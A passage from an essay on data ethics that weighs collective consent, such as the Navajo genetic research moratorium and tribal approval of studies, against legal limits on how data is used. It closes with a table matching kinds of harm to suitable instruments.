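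Collective refusal can block useful research. By 2026 the Navajo moratorium had lasted 24 years. Claw and colleagues report that Indigenous people make up less than 0.05% of participants in genetic research worldwide, so doctors know less about which findings apply to them. A small group's refusal barely affects a large drug-safety study, but it can leave the group itself without answers. Many other barriers contribute to this underrepresentation, including distrust deepened by cases like the Havasupai's. In the Navajo survey, people who knew about the moratorium were more willing to give samples if the community was involved and its leaders had approved the study. They also tended to be more willing to see the moratorium lifted. People who knew about it may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that oversight brings in volunteers, but it suggests that people who value oversight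 aren't simply hostile to research.

The last objection is that limits on how data is used work better than collective consent. A rule that forbids health insurers to use genetic information protects Ruth whatever her relatives do. It needs no membership list, vote or trustee, and it still works when an insurer's model sorts people into a million groups. This objection seems right for prices, loans and jobs, where collective consent would take much more administration and produce a worse result.

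It is less convincing where the harm lies in the finding itself. No legislature is likely to forbid research into ancient migration, and most people would not want it to. Only the Havasupai could say that such research on them was unacceptable. Workplaces have a similar need for local knowledge, since a general law can't anticipate every scheduling tool in every warehouse. Somebody must also enforce the limits, and a person who doesn't know about an inference can't. The instruments therefore suit different harms:

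| Harm | Instrument that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A study draws unwelcome conclusions about a whole people | Approval by that people's own government, as well as individual consent | Members who live elsewhere, unclear leadership |
| An employer monitors its staff | Collective bargaining | Applicants have no vote |
| Patients' data sits in a company's hands instead of helping research | Cooperative or trust | Few members, and loyalty only to them |
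| A company breaks the law in a way that costs many people a little | Representative action | Comes after the harm |
| An insurer, lender or employer uses data from relatives or strangers against someone | Use limit | Needs a regulator that looks |

None of the group instruments fits the case of Ruth's sister and her calendar. The two sisters could easily reach a unanimous decision, but nobody wants to hold a family vote before writing down a hospital appointment, and nobody could enforce the result. The sister did nothing wrong by recording it. A rule for this case has to bind the app that reads the calendar and the companies that buy what it finds.
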